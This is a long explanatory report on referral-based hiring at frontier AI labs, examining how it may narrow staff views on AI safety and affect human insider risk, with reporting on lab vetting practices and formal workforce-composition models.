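# Referral-based hiring at frontier AI labs: its effects on viewpoint diversity and insider risk

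## Referral hiring, viewpoint diversity and insider risk: the basic ideas

Referral-based hiring means filling jobs with people whom current employees recommend or introduce. Most industries use it, and between 30 and 50 per cent of workers report that they found their current job through a referral, according to IZA World of Labor's *How do social networks affect labor markets?*, a review of the economic research. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also recruit partly through people their staff already know, and they look for commitment to the company's mission as well as skill. This raises the questions of whether such hiring narrows the range of views on AI safety inside a lab, and whether it keeps out people who would steal, leak or sabotage, or gathers them in groups.

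Referral hiring can affect viewpoint diversity and insider risk differently, because a recommendation may be good evidence of a person's honesty but not of their opinions, or the reverse. A lab whose staff vouch only for longtime colleagues might never hire anyone who steals from it, yet still fill up with people who learned to think about AI in the same small circle. Another lab's staff might recommend friends who disagree with them about nearly everything, but if nobody checks those friends because a colleague has vouched for them, one may turn out to be selling the lab's secrets.

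### Channel, weight, filter and team move

A referral hire is someone who joins after a current employee, the referrer, recommended or introduced them. Trust-based hiring is a wider term for any hiring that gives weight to personal vouching, or to a candidate's apparent commitment to the mission, in addition to tested skill. People tend to group four practices under these names, though a lab could adopt or drop each one separately.

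A hiring channel is the way a candidate comes to an employer's attention. A channel that relies on employees' acquaintances changes who applies, even if the employer treats every application the same way.

Weight is the extra credit an employer gives an application because it came with a recommendation. Suppose a lab receives 100 applications, 20 of them through referrals, and hires 5 per cent of each kind, which makes one referral hire and four others. If it instead hires 20 per cent of the referred applicants, it takes on four of each, and the referral share of new staff rises from a fifth to a half even though the same people applied. Employers vary a great deal in how much weight they give referrals. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, studied a European grocery chain that hired 97 per cent of the applicants its workers referred. The firm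 in *Stages of the recruitment process and the referrer's performance effect* rejected people referred by its weaker performers more often than applicants with no referral, and gave people referred by its strong performers no advantage over unreferred applicants. Referred candidates were still less likely to withdraw, so their share of the remaining pool could grow without any favour from the firm.

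Of the four practices, a values filter selects most directly on belief. It applies to every candidate, whether or not they know someone at the lab, and usually takes the form of a culture interview, which judges a candidate's values and fit with the company. A lab that stopped using referrals could still hire for agreement through these interviews.

In a team move, a lab hires several people from one former employer at about the same time, with or without a referral from a current employee. They arrive with shared habits and with loyalties to one another that predate their loyalty to the lab. Their risk may therefore be correlated, meaning that if one of them is harmful, the others are more likely to be harmful too. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) counted 128 people, 11.5 per cent of the malicious insiders in its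 case collection, who had colluded with at least one other insider. The count does not separate colluders who met on the job from those who arrived as friends, so it is only weak evidence about team moves.

### Why people recommend people like themselves

A keen cyclist asked to bring a friend to a quiz night will quite likely bring another cyclist. Part of the reason is that people who ride enjoy each other's company, and much of the rest is that the cyclist met most of these cycling friends on rides. Sociologists call this pattern homophily, the tendency of people to know, and so to recommend, others like themselves.

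*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), the standard review of homophily, separates the similarity expected from the make-up of the available pool ("baseline" homophily) from any similarity above that level ("inbreeding" homophily). A machine-learning researcher who recommends another machine-learning researcher may simply be drawing on the people within reach. If the researcher's friends also hold unusually similar views on AI risk compared with the field as a whole, that is inbreeding homophily, though it need not come from a preference for similar people. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* found that very similar pairs in a large university community were more likely than average to form new ties, but also that people formed ties heavily with friends of friends and with those who shared their activities, which limited whom they could choose. A referral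 programme could therefore bring in people similar to the existing staff even if no referrer wanted it to.

It is less certain that friends also share opinions. Adults do associate with people of their own political leaning, but McPherson and colleagues could not tell whether they were drawn together by politics or by a related trait, such as education or religion. They also cite studies in which people assumed that their friends agreed with them but had never discussed the subjects on which they differed. An engineer may therefore recommend a friend in the mistaken belief that they think alike about AI risk. Referrals may well reduce diversity of background more reliably than diversity of belief.

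### Background, belief and dissent

In *What's the Difference?*, Harrison and Klein (2007) argue that a group is diverse only with respect to a specific attribute. At a lab, viewpoint diversity is the spread of beliefs among its staff about AI risk and what the lab should do about it. A lab could employ people from thirty countries and still have very little viewpoint diversity.

Even a spread of beliefs can mean two things. Harrison and Klein use "separation" for differences of position along one scale and "variety" for differences in kind of knowledge or experience. Their third type of diversity, "disparity", concerns unequal pay and status. In their example, a research team of eight has the most separation possible when half revere qualitative methods and half despise them. Another team of eight has the most variety possible because each member has a different profession, such as psychologist,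 engineer or physician. Theorists usually expect separation to bring conflict and poor cohesion, and variety to bring better decisions. So a lab that hires for agreement might have fewer quarrels over whether its work is too dangerous, but it might also lack a colleague who knows about a kind of failure that nobody else has thought of.

Most labour-market research on referrals records ethnicity, sex, education, neighbourhood and wages, because surveys and government files contain those data. It does not measure viewpoint diversity or insider risk. A finding that referrals reproduce the ethnic make-up of a workforce is evidence about viewpoint diversity only to the extent that background and belief are correlated, and how closely they are correlated among AI researchers is a separate empirical question.

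Dissent is disagreement that somebody voices, inside the organisation or outside it. Staff with widely different beliefs may all keep quiet. In a podcast debate published by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, the organisational psychologist Rosalind Searle described work on why people stay silent about wrongdoing around them. Paul Martin, a former head of Britain's protective-security authority, drew the lesson that staff who distrust their organisation will not use its reporting channels, however many it sets up. Members of a cohesive group may also talk themselves out of their doubts, a failure that the psychologist Irving Janis named groupthink. Counts of open letters and resignations therefore measure dissent, and are only indirect evidence of what a lab's staff believe.

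### What an insider is

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies ideas from managing human staff to AI systems, uses "insider" only for someone who breaks an organisation's trust through conduct that could harm it. The organisation has trusted this person with access to valuable things, such as data, buildings or intellectual property, and the insider misuses that access or intends to. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used a similar definition until May 2023, when it widened "insider" to mean anyone who has or had authorised access or inside knowledge, because people can also cause harm without meaning to. It kept "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. The definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, also covers complacent and unintentional acts.

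A broad definition of "insider" is more useful for questions about hiring, because an employer decides whom to trust before any betrayal has happened. In this sense, an insider is anyone an organisation has trusted with access who may misuse it. Insider risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from such people, through theft, leaks, sabotage or carelessness. At an AI lab, their access may include a model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy.

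This definition does not include holding an unpopular opinion. *Insider Threat Awareness Brief 2024* (2024), a US government training document, excludes lawful speech and the use of legitimate whistleblowing channels from insider threats. The boundary is harder to draw when an employee gives confidential documents to a journalist out of concern for safety, because that is both dissent and a leak. In the CREST debate, Martin objected to the label "malicious" for a similar reason, citing Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who secretly worked for Britain and was seen as a hero there and a traitor in the Soviet Union.

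A referrer can vouch for some parts of a candidate's trustworthiness better than others. Martin and Mercer adopt a model in which trustworthiness has four parts: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. A former colleague has seen the candidate's competence and consistency in daily work, but intentions towards a new employer are much harder to observe. Devotion to the lab is not proof of trustworthiness either, because Martin distinguishes being trustworthy from loyalty, which is sticking with a relationship when a better offer comes along. Employers can learn more through vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history, contacts and finances before hiring or during employment. A referral may add to those checks, but there is a danger that it replaces them.

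### Three routes to becoming a harmful insider

Apart from accidents and former staff, *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021), guidance from NPSA's predecessor CPNI, lists three kinds of employee who do deliberate harm: those who joined in order to do it, those who joined honestly but were later recruited or coerced by an outside party, and those who start on their own initiative. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. However, infiltrators backed by a foreign intelligence service are presumably among the hardest to catch, so case collections may contain too few of them.

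A referrer could help most in detecting infiltrators, because they are the only insiders who already intend harm when they are hired. Someone who shared an office with the candidate for five years knows that the career on the CV is real and may notice a story that does not fit. A referrer who met the candidate at two conferences knows little about the candidate's history, and a patient infiltrator could cultivate that kind of acquaintance to get a recommendation.

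Outsiders recruit some employees only after they are hired, so there is no plot to notice at the time of hiring. But a candidate may already have heavy debts, or ties to people who could apply pressure. Formal vetting looks for these, while friends may not know of them or may think it disloyal to mention them. In the Carnegie Mellon University collection, outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the malicious insiders, or 14 per cent.

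The self-starter is even harder to foresee. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* (2025) describes a path that begins with personal predispositions, such as poor coping under stress or the lack of a support network. Stress then acts on these, worrying behaviour appears at work, and the employer responds badly or ignores it. Only the predispositions exist at the time of hiring, and most people who have them never harm anyone. Harmful insiders also have a low base rate, meaning they are rare in the whole group before anyone is tested, so even a shrewd referrer who worries about a friend's temperament will usually be worrying about a harmless person.

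### Selection and treatment

If referral hires at a lab turn out to agree with one another more than other staff do, the cause may be selection, meaning they already agreed when they were hired. It may also be treatment, meaning the workplace changed them, for example through time spent with the friends who referred them. The same pattern can appear if those who disagreed have already left. An employer who wants more disagreement needs to know which explanation applies, because a change in recruiting doesn't address how colleagues influence one another after they are hired.

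For decades, researchers attributed similarities between teenage friends, such as in schoolwork or marijuana use, to peer influence. McPherson and colleagues recount that studies in the 1970s then followed teenagers over time and found that most of the similarity came from their choosing similar friends. The balance between choice and influence may be different in a company, where people choose their colleagues less freely than teenagers choose their friends.

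Treatment can raise or lower insider risk. A referrer who sits near the new recruit may spot trouble early, and Martin considers colleagues the best detectors. But the referrer may also cover for a friend. In the CREST debate, Searle described a case at a scientific organisation where colleagues joked with an awkward employee and cast him as "007". This gave him a way to fit in at last, but his colleagues were unwittingly encouraging behaviour that made him a serious threat and that no interview could have screened out.

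Comparing referred staff with other staff does not separate selection from treatment, and it can miss a larger effect on the whole workforce. Friebel and colleagues randomly assigned 238 grocery stores to have a referral programme or not. Referred workers were 45 per cent less likely to quit than similar colleagues. Better selection may explain part of this, but so may the referral bonuses, which the firm paid only if both referrer and recruit stayed five months. The programme also cut turnover by about 15 per cent across whole stores, including stores where nobody referred anyone. Surveys suggested that workers felt respected when the firm gave them a say in hiring. About 95 per cent of the financial gain came from staff who were not referral hires. Comparing the two groups within a store would have missed this gain, because both groups stayed longer. A lab's hiring practices could similarly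 change how freely all staff speak, including those who were not referred.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Company documents show what a lab says it looks for, but rarely how often interviewers reject candidates over their values. Researchers can use formal models to work out the consequences of stated assumptions, such as how far a slight preference for similar friends shifts a workforce after many rounds of referral, but they need other evidence to estimate the size of that preference.

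Personnel records usually identify the referral hires, but they generally lack detail about the tie between referrer and recruit and often cover a single firm, according to IZA World of Labor. Government records cover far more people, but researchers have to infer the referrals. One study of Boston found that two people living on the same block were three times as likely to work for the same firm as two people from different blocks of the same neighbourhood. Comparing people within a neighbourhood allows for the tendency of similar people to live near each other. Random assignment, as in the grocery stores, gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but so far that evidence covers outcomes such as turnover, in jobs quite unlike AI research. In laboratory experiments, researchers can control what each member of a group believes and watch the group decide, but participants have much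 less at stake than their careers.

The public record of dissent comes from the AI labs but leaves out everyone who kept quiet. Case files on spies and fraudsters show their routes and motives, but they cover only people who were caught and usually lack a comparison group of harmless colleagues. Insider cases at AI companies are the most relevant evidence, but there are the fewest of them. Expert guidance draws on long experience of insider cases, much of it secret, although Martin himself says personnel security still rests largely on custom and supposition.

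## How frontier labs recruit and vet staff

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the share of its hires that come through referrals. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much referral hiring affects viewpoint diversity or insider risk at either lab, and research from other industries can only suggest what would happen if the share were large. Public information about the rest of the hiring process varies by lab. Journalists have reported most on Anthropic's interviews, and OpenAI's leaders have written and talked about recruiting. Google DeepMind and Meta appear mainly in news about researchers changing employers, and there is very little information about xAI.

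Both Anthropic and OpenAI take referrals. In an anonymous Glassdoor interview review, *Recruiter Interview* (2024), a candidate reported applying to Anthropic through an employee referral. Another candidate reported the same about OpenAI in Glassdoor's *Senior Technical Recruiter Interview* (2025). Neither got an offer, so a referral doesn't guarantee a job. Two reviews are too few to tell how many other applicants are referred.

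OpenAI's managers seem quick to think of referrals, even for senior posts. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a public conversation, its head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, described how he got the job. When the chief people officer told him over dinner that the company needed a head of recruiting, he replied that he had "a bunch of really good referrals", but she wanted him for the job.

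### Friends of friends

About two years before OpenAI was founded, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a blog post for startup founders called *How to hire*. Altman (2013) wrote that friends and friends of friends were the best source of candidates he had seen, "by at least a 10x margin", and advised founders to get from each outstanding recruit the names of everyone else they should try to hire. He gave no data for the tenfold margin and was writing for companies with a handful of staff, so the post is evidence of his outlook but not of how OpenAI hires today. Holloway's hiring guide, *Candidate Sources*, quotes the passage as very common advice in technical hiring but adds a warning.

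Altman also thought a startup should want a range of opinions, but he called a range of values bad and told founders to turn away otherwise good candidates who did not fit the culture. The distinction between opinions and values is easy to apply to an argument about programming languages, but much harder to apply to the belief that a lab should stop training larger models until it understands the ones it has. That belief is partly a forecast of how dangerous the models will be and partly a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. One interviewer could welcome it as a difference of opinion, and another could reject the candidate for not sharing the company's values.

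Candela's remarks are similarly ambiguous. He told the audience that people want to work with "like-minded people", which could mean people who agree about AI, but he then described a temperament, that of people who jump into the unknown although they are afraid. He also said he took the recruiting job partly to help bring in people "really aligned with our mission". OpenAI's stated mission is to build artificial general intelligence that benefits everyone, which people with very different views about safety could support.

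Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that "we try to hire people that we trust". He was explaining why he can be frank with his staff, who then numbered about 2,500 and whom he addresses every two weeks about the company's models, its rivals and world politics. He did not say that Anthropic finds such people through employee referrals.

Amodei said that everyone at Anthropic is "on the same page about the mission" and that they debate how best to accomplish it. An employee could therefore argue that the company is releasing models too quickly without disagreeing with the mission. Someone who thinks no company should build frontier models disagrees with the mission itself and would presumably struggle to get hired. Frank internal talks also increase the damage a bad hire could do, since an insider who wanted to pass on Anthropic's plans could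 learn a great deal by attending them.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic puts every candidate through a culture interview, according to people familiar with the process who spoke to the news site Axios in August 2026. Colleagues or managers nominate the employees who conduct it. In Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, an anonymous applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A likely explanation, from a former employee, is that interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

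The stock question tests both how much a candidate cares about money and whether they would accept Anthropic giving up on AI for the sake of safety. Candidates who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated may find the second part hard to accept, even if they care little about money, while those who think the dangers are extreme will find it easy. If interviewers mark people down for the wrong answer, the question will tend to remove candidates who think the dangers are exaggerated. Some of the people most worried about AI, meanwhile, may never apply.

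It is unclear how heavily a poor answer counts. One poster on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, reported telling the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. This is one person's impression of one conversation. Reporting by The Information, a technology news site, suggests that the interview matters a lot. People who had gone through the process told the site that Anthropic gives its behavioural interview more weight than other firms do and focuses more on ethics. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants get through it unscathed. *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, a blog post by the venture capital firm SignalFire, quotes an Anthropic recruiter who described interviewers as "genuinely invested in finding the right cultural fit".

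The stock question is probably a weak defence against harmful insiders. An infiltrator would know which answer to give, and so would most candidates who had read about the interview. Some candidates spend thousands of dollars preparing with private coaches or engineers at leading AI firms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. Answers to the moral-quandary question may be harder to fake, because an interviewer can ask for details of what happened and notice when they don't fit together. There seems to be no published evidence that answers to either question predict how people behave after Anthropic hires them.

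Axios found differing accounts of when Anthropic began asking candidates about money. Two former employees said the question had not previously been part of the process, while posts on Blind indicate that interviewers were asking it in 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had said in a video about two years earlier that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be true if the company has always held the interview but added the money question later, with some interviewers adopting it before others.

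### Moves between labs

Even a lab that accepted no referrals would hire many people its staff already know, because the supply of experienced researchers is small. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the frontier labs as hiring from the same small pool and gives examples from 2026. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google for Anthropic. Several researchers whom Meta had recruited at great expense soon left, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

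A returning employee such as Weng needs no referrer, because former colleagues can judge her from their own experience. Movement between labs has mixed effects on viewpoint diversity. A researcher from a rival may bring a different view of what counts as a safe release, which widens the range of views at the new lab. But if the labs mostly exchange the same few hundred people, the range across the industry stays the same, and every lab will lack any view that nobody in that group holds.

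Some of these moves involve groups. According to Holloway, a senior hire at a startup commonly brings one or two people from a previous team. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. That total includes people who moved separately over several years, so it does not measure team moves. However, Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, appears to have drawn many former colleagues to the OpenAI hardware project he leads. Zero G Talent, a recruitment site that cites The Information, puts the project at roughly 300 people, many of them from Apple.

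Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires during recruitment. If this is true, the hiring company may also be at risk, because people who reveal one employer's secrets to get a job might later reveal the next employer's secrets too.

Altman's post also recommends getting to know candidates by having them do a day or two of paid work before hiring them. A research fellowship that can lead to a job works similarly but lasts for months. The lab sees how a fellow behaves on ordinary days, which is better evidence of reliability than an interview. The fellow also has time to pick up the lab's way of thinking, so a former fellow who agrees with colleagues on their first day as an employee may have acquired those opinions during the fellowship.

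### Growth and the closed network

The labs' rapid growth makes it harder to see them as closed circles of friends. Contrary Research, citing a November 2024 statement by Dario Amodei, reports that Anthropic grew from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year, and then deliberately slowed its hiring. By February 2026 it had about 2,500. Fore (2026), in Fortune, still gave "more than 2,500" in August 2026, while Mentat, a less reliable source, had put the number at roughly 5,000 that June. Even on the lower figures, at least 62 per cent of Anthropic's staff in February 2026 had joined in the previous fifteen months or so.

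A lab could grow this quickly while relying heavily on referrals. Anthropic added at least 650 people when it grew from 300 to 950. If 80 per cent of them had come through referrals, the 520 referral hires would have required fewer than two successful referrals for each of the original 300 employees, and new recruits could have made some of them. If the share had been 40 per cent, around the middle of the range that workers report across the labour market, 260 people would have joined through referrals and 390 without one, more than the number of original staff.

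Newcomers' former employers give a rough idea of how many were strangers. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* analysed 1,680 résumés and found that 405 people had worked at Google, 273 at Meta and 197 at Amazon. The article contrasts this with the expectation that most would come from OpenAI or DeepMind. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so two of its former engineers may never have met. BestHub is a weak source, and its sample leans towards engineering. About 40 per cent of the jobs were in infrastructure, and only 3.3 per cent involved reinforcement learning, a method for training models by rewarding good results. A small group of researchers who have known each other for years could still make the main decisions about safety, even if thousands of engineers arrived as strangers.

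Both labs also look for candidates outside their employees' circles. Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team*, invites engineers to apply directly. OpenAI employs specialist recruiters, but its job advert for a *Principal Recruiter, Strategic AI Talent* describes the research recruiting team as "an embedded part of the research organization" that works side by side with researchers. Recruiters in that position can easily ask researchers whom they rate, so employees may have suggested some of the candidates the recruiters approach. A company's statistics could list these candidates as found by recruiters, which would understate the influence of employees' networks.

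Amodei appears to think that growth has let in people with different motives. A source familiar with the matter told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons or for the money. If so, the stock question may be meant to keep the workforce committed to the mission after Anthropic outgrew the circle of people its staff could vouch for. The culture interview would also now have more influence than referrals on what new employees believe, because every recruit has to go through it.

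### Checks on applicants and staff

The engineer who spoke to The Information said that, for many candidates, Anthropic's recruiters also contact former colleagues and friends to ask about the candidate's character. This gives acquaintances a say even over people who applied without a referral. It is unclear whether candidates choose whom the recruiters call. If they do, a dishonest candidate would choose friends who would give a good report. Recruiters might learn more by calling someone the candidate didn't expect.

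Some applicants use false identities, so they have no genuine history to ask about. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, says that "individuals seeking employment under false identities" have already targeted the company and that it expects more of them (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The report of past attempts is stronger evidence than the warning about future ones, which would mean little on its own because companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in these filings. However, the statement doesn't specify how many people tried, who they worked for or whether Anthropic hired any of them.

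A referrer who has worked with a candidate can help expose a false identity, but referrals offer less protection against a second danger in the filing, that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. Even an honest recruit may have relatives in a country whose government wants Anthropic's models. Labs therefore need to keep monitoring for signs of such pressure after hiring and make it easy for employees to report being approached.

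Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. The statement about vetting is not very informative, since "strict" could describe anything from a criminal-records check to a long investigation of someone's finances and foreign contacts. Anthropic and OpenAI both have access to people who understand espionage. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025, and its members include David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its global head of corporate security in August 2025, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency.

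Other details come from anonymous sources. As Constantin recounts, the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, and that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans. It also reported that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas. At Meta, other staff cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

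AI companies may hire former intelligence officers to win business as well as to protect against spies. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush to recruit them to contracts that companies hope to win from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Someone hired to win those contracts may not work on insider risk, so the number of former intelligence officers at a lab would be a poor measure of its security. These recruits may add some variety of experience to a workforce of engineers, but former colleagues from the same agency may also recommend one another for jobs.

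How much damage a bad hire can do depends on what the lab lets its employees see. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. It was published after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in a conference room. The sources said that OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, so anybody with access to it could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Staff had complained to senior leaders and the board about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

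OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not contain its model weights. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. One of the anonymous sources agreed that OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work, and another person said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of its production engineers onto improving security. Tighter access makes a lab less dependent on having hired the right people, but it also leaves fewer employees who know enough about a project to object to it.

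## Formal models of narrowing views and linked risks

An employer who cannot tell good applicants from bad ones has a reason to ask its best staff to recommend people they know. Montgomery (1991), in *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*, modeled this idea, and Casella and Hanaki (2008), in *Information channels in labor markets*, gave a simpler version. In the simpler version, half of all workers are productive and half produce nothing, and firms cannot tell them apart before hiring. Each firm has one employee, whose productivity it knows. Each young job-seeker knows one older, employed worker, and the two are of the same type with probability α, which is greater than one half. Someone recommended by a productive employee is therefore productive with probability α, compared with one half for workers overall.

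Referrals also lower the share of productive workers in the open market. Suppose α is 0.8 and only firms with productive employees ask for referrals. About 63 per cent of those employees know at least one young worker, so about 32 per cent of all young workers get jobs through referrals, and four-fifths of them are productive. Of the remaining young workers, only 36 per cent are productive. A firm that advertises openly then hires from a less productive pool, which gives it another reason to use referrals.

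Casella and Hanaki added an exam to a model of referral hiring. Workers pay to take it, and productive workers are more likely to pass. Firms still hired through referrals under most of the assumptions they tried. Unless the exam is extremely accurate, it has to be expensive to deter unproductive workers, but then a productive worker will accept a lower wage from a friend's firm to avoid paying for it. Better tests of skill might therefore do little to reduce referral hiring at AI labs.

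The firm's advantage depends on knowing that its own employee is productive. A lab can probably judge this for coding or research, but it does not know which of its staff are harmful insiders. Alpha also applies to unproductive workers, who tend to know other unproductive workers. If harmful people also tend to know each other, one undetected insider may bring in another. The model also leaves out any disadvantage of similarity, since a worker's output does not depend on what colleagues believe.

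Galenianos (2020), in *Referral Networks and Inequality*, questions the assumption that people refer others like themselves. Montgomery took this homophily as given, whereas Galenianos let workers choose which contacts to cultivate. In his model, both strong and weak candidates put most of their effort into getting to know strong ones, who receive most of the referrals. At a lab, staff with an unpopular view might likewise recommend prominent researchers who hold the popular one, because those contacts are more useful to them. Referrals from both groups would then favour the majority view.

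### How a founding group's views carry forward

Rubineau and Fernandez (2015), in *Tipping points*, asked what referrals do to the make-up of a workforce over many rounds of hiring. They treated a firm as a population that reproduces, with each employee referring a replacement. Their two groups were men and women. If m is the share of men among the people whom men refer, and w is the share of women among the people whom women refer, the workforce settles at:

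long-run share of women = (1 − m) / (2 − m − w)

The starting mix does not appear in the formula, so a firm that starts with almost no women ends up half female even if both sexes refer their own sex 95 per cent of the time. This happens because the few women whom men refer go on to refer mostly women.

The same arithmetic applies to views, as long as people keep the views they arrive with. Suppose 10 per cent of a hypothetical lab's founding staff hold a minority view, for example that labs should pause training larger models, compared with 30 per cent of qualified people outside the lab. The lab makes 70 per cent of its hires through referrals and the rest through open applications. Referrers who hold the minority view recommend someone who shares it 65 per cent of the time, while other referrers recommend someone who holds it 15 per cent of the time.

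Twenty per cent of the first referral hires hold the minority view (0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.15). With open applicants included, the share in the first cohort is 23 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the lab had hired everyone openly. If each cohort replaces the previous one, the share rises to 28 per cent in the second cohort, 29 per cent in the third and 30 per cent in the long run. The gap with open hiring closes more slowly if the lab keeps its founders and grows. A lab that triples in size three times, from 100 people to 2,700, ends up at 26 per cent, compared with 29 per cent under open hiring.

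The long-run share matches the outside share because the example assumes balanced friendships. If 100 outsiders make one recommendation each, the 30 with the minority view direct an average of 10.5 (35 per cent) to the other camp, and the 70 others direct an average of 10.5 (15 per cent) to the minority. These figures should match because friendship is mutual, provided that people in both camps have equally many friends and are equally likely to recommend them.

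In *Missing Links*, Rubineau and Fernandez (2013) assumed instead that each sex's referrals lean 10 percentage points towards that sex, compared with applicants who had no referral, and found that homophily alone could leave a lasting skew. Most referrers belong to the larger group, so the two leanings do not cancel out. Under the same rule, the invented lab would settle at 27 per cent instead of 30. The result for a real lab would depend on how closed each camp's friendships are. People with an unusual view of AI may well have more closed friendships than everyone else, as in the example, but nobody seems to have measured this among AI researchers.

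### Unequal referring, hiring and leaving

A larger and more lasting change occurs when the two camps refer at different rates. If majority-view staff refer twice as often per head, the minority share settles near 24 per cent. Majority-view staff might refer more because they are more senior and know more people, or because they are happier to recommend their employer, while someone who thinks the lab is reckless may hesitate to bring a friend into it.

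Rubineau and Fernandez write that recruiting through other channels changes only how fast a workforce's composition settles, but their proof assumes that all staff come through referrals. In the invented lab, open applications also affect the final composition. Without open applications, the minority share would settle at 21 per cent.

Other inequalities have stronger effects. The table applies each change separately to the same lab, holding its size constant.

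| Change to the invented lab | Long-run minority share |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Majority-view staff refer twice as often per head | 24% |
| Minority-view candidates pass the interviews half as often | 14% |
| Minority-view staff leave twice as often | 14% |

Interviews and departures matter more here than referrals because they affect everyone, while referrals affect only 70 per cent of hires, and only to the extent that the two camps' friends differ. Rubineau and Fernandez found a similar pattern in their own model, where a bias in who applies outweighs an equally large bias in who refers. A lab that wanted a wider range of views might therefore gain more from examining its culture interview and its resignations than from limiting referrals. Referrals still make the problem worse. If minority-view staff left twice as often but the lab hired only through open applications, the minority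 share would be 18 per cent, compared with 14 per cent with referrals.

Small biases also add up. Suppose majority-view staff refer candidates 25 per cent more often, minority-view candidates pass interviews at 80 per cent of the majority-view rate, and minority-view staff leave 25 per cent more often. The minority share then falls to 17 per cent, although the lab might not notice any of these differences in a year's records.

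The 2013 model includes "exit chains", in which people become more likely to leave when their referrer or recruit leaves, and less likely to leave while that person stays. Rubineau and Fernandez based the strength of this effect on a call centre where a referrer's departure nearly doubled the recruit's chance of leaving. In their simulations, referral ties mostly kept people from leaving, which helped whichever group referred more. Exit chains and differences in who refers accounted for over a third of the total skew in a firm whose applicants without referrals were 65 per cent women.

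The same ties can work in favour of the smaller group. In the simulation where men referred more than women and exit chains were strong, the skew shrank by 79 per cent. A draft of *Missing Links* (Rubineau and Fernandez, 2009) gives a simpler case, a job with 1,000 workers, 70 per cent of them women. If a quarter of each sex refers someone, 74 per cent of the referred applicants are women. If 35 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women refer someone, the figure is 70 per cent, the same as women's share of the workforce. A lab could try the equivalent by asking its dissenters for referrals, but they would first have to be willing to identify themselves.

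Ties between former colleagues can also mix views across labs. Researchers at Linköping University (2021) describe a "Trojan-horse" mechanism, in which someone leaves a workplace where they were in the minority and the colleagues who follow them are likely to come from its majority. For example, a cautious researcher who moved from a bold lab to a cautious one might later attract bold former colleagues to it.

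All these results treat a person's group as fixed, which is reasonable for sex but much less so for opinions. A new recruit may adopt the majority's view within months, which has the same effect on the minority share as a departure. Rubineau and Fernandez also tried a version in which same-group referral rates followed the current mix of staff. An even split was then unstable, and any small deviation grew until the workforce was all male or all female. They set this version aside because the rates they had measured for men and women were fairly stable across workplaces. It may be more accurate for views, since people who work together become friends and talk about AI.

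### Schneider's cycle of attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organisations grow more uniform even without referrals. People apply to organisations whose values they share, the organisations select those who fit, and misfits leave (Billsberry 2004, *ASA theory*). Schneider expected this to make organisations ingrown and resistant to change. In the speech that introduced the theory, he called people's attributes "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*).

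The hypothetical lab shows how selection and attrition could work together, though Schneider did not express his theory as a formula. Attraction would lower the minority view's starting share from 30 per cent, because some people who hold that view would never apply.

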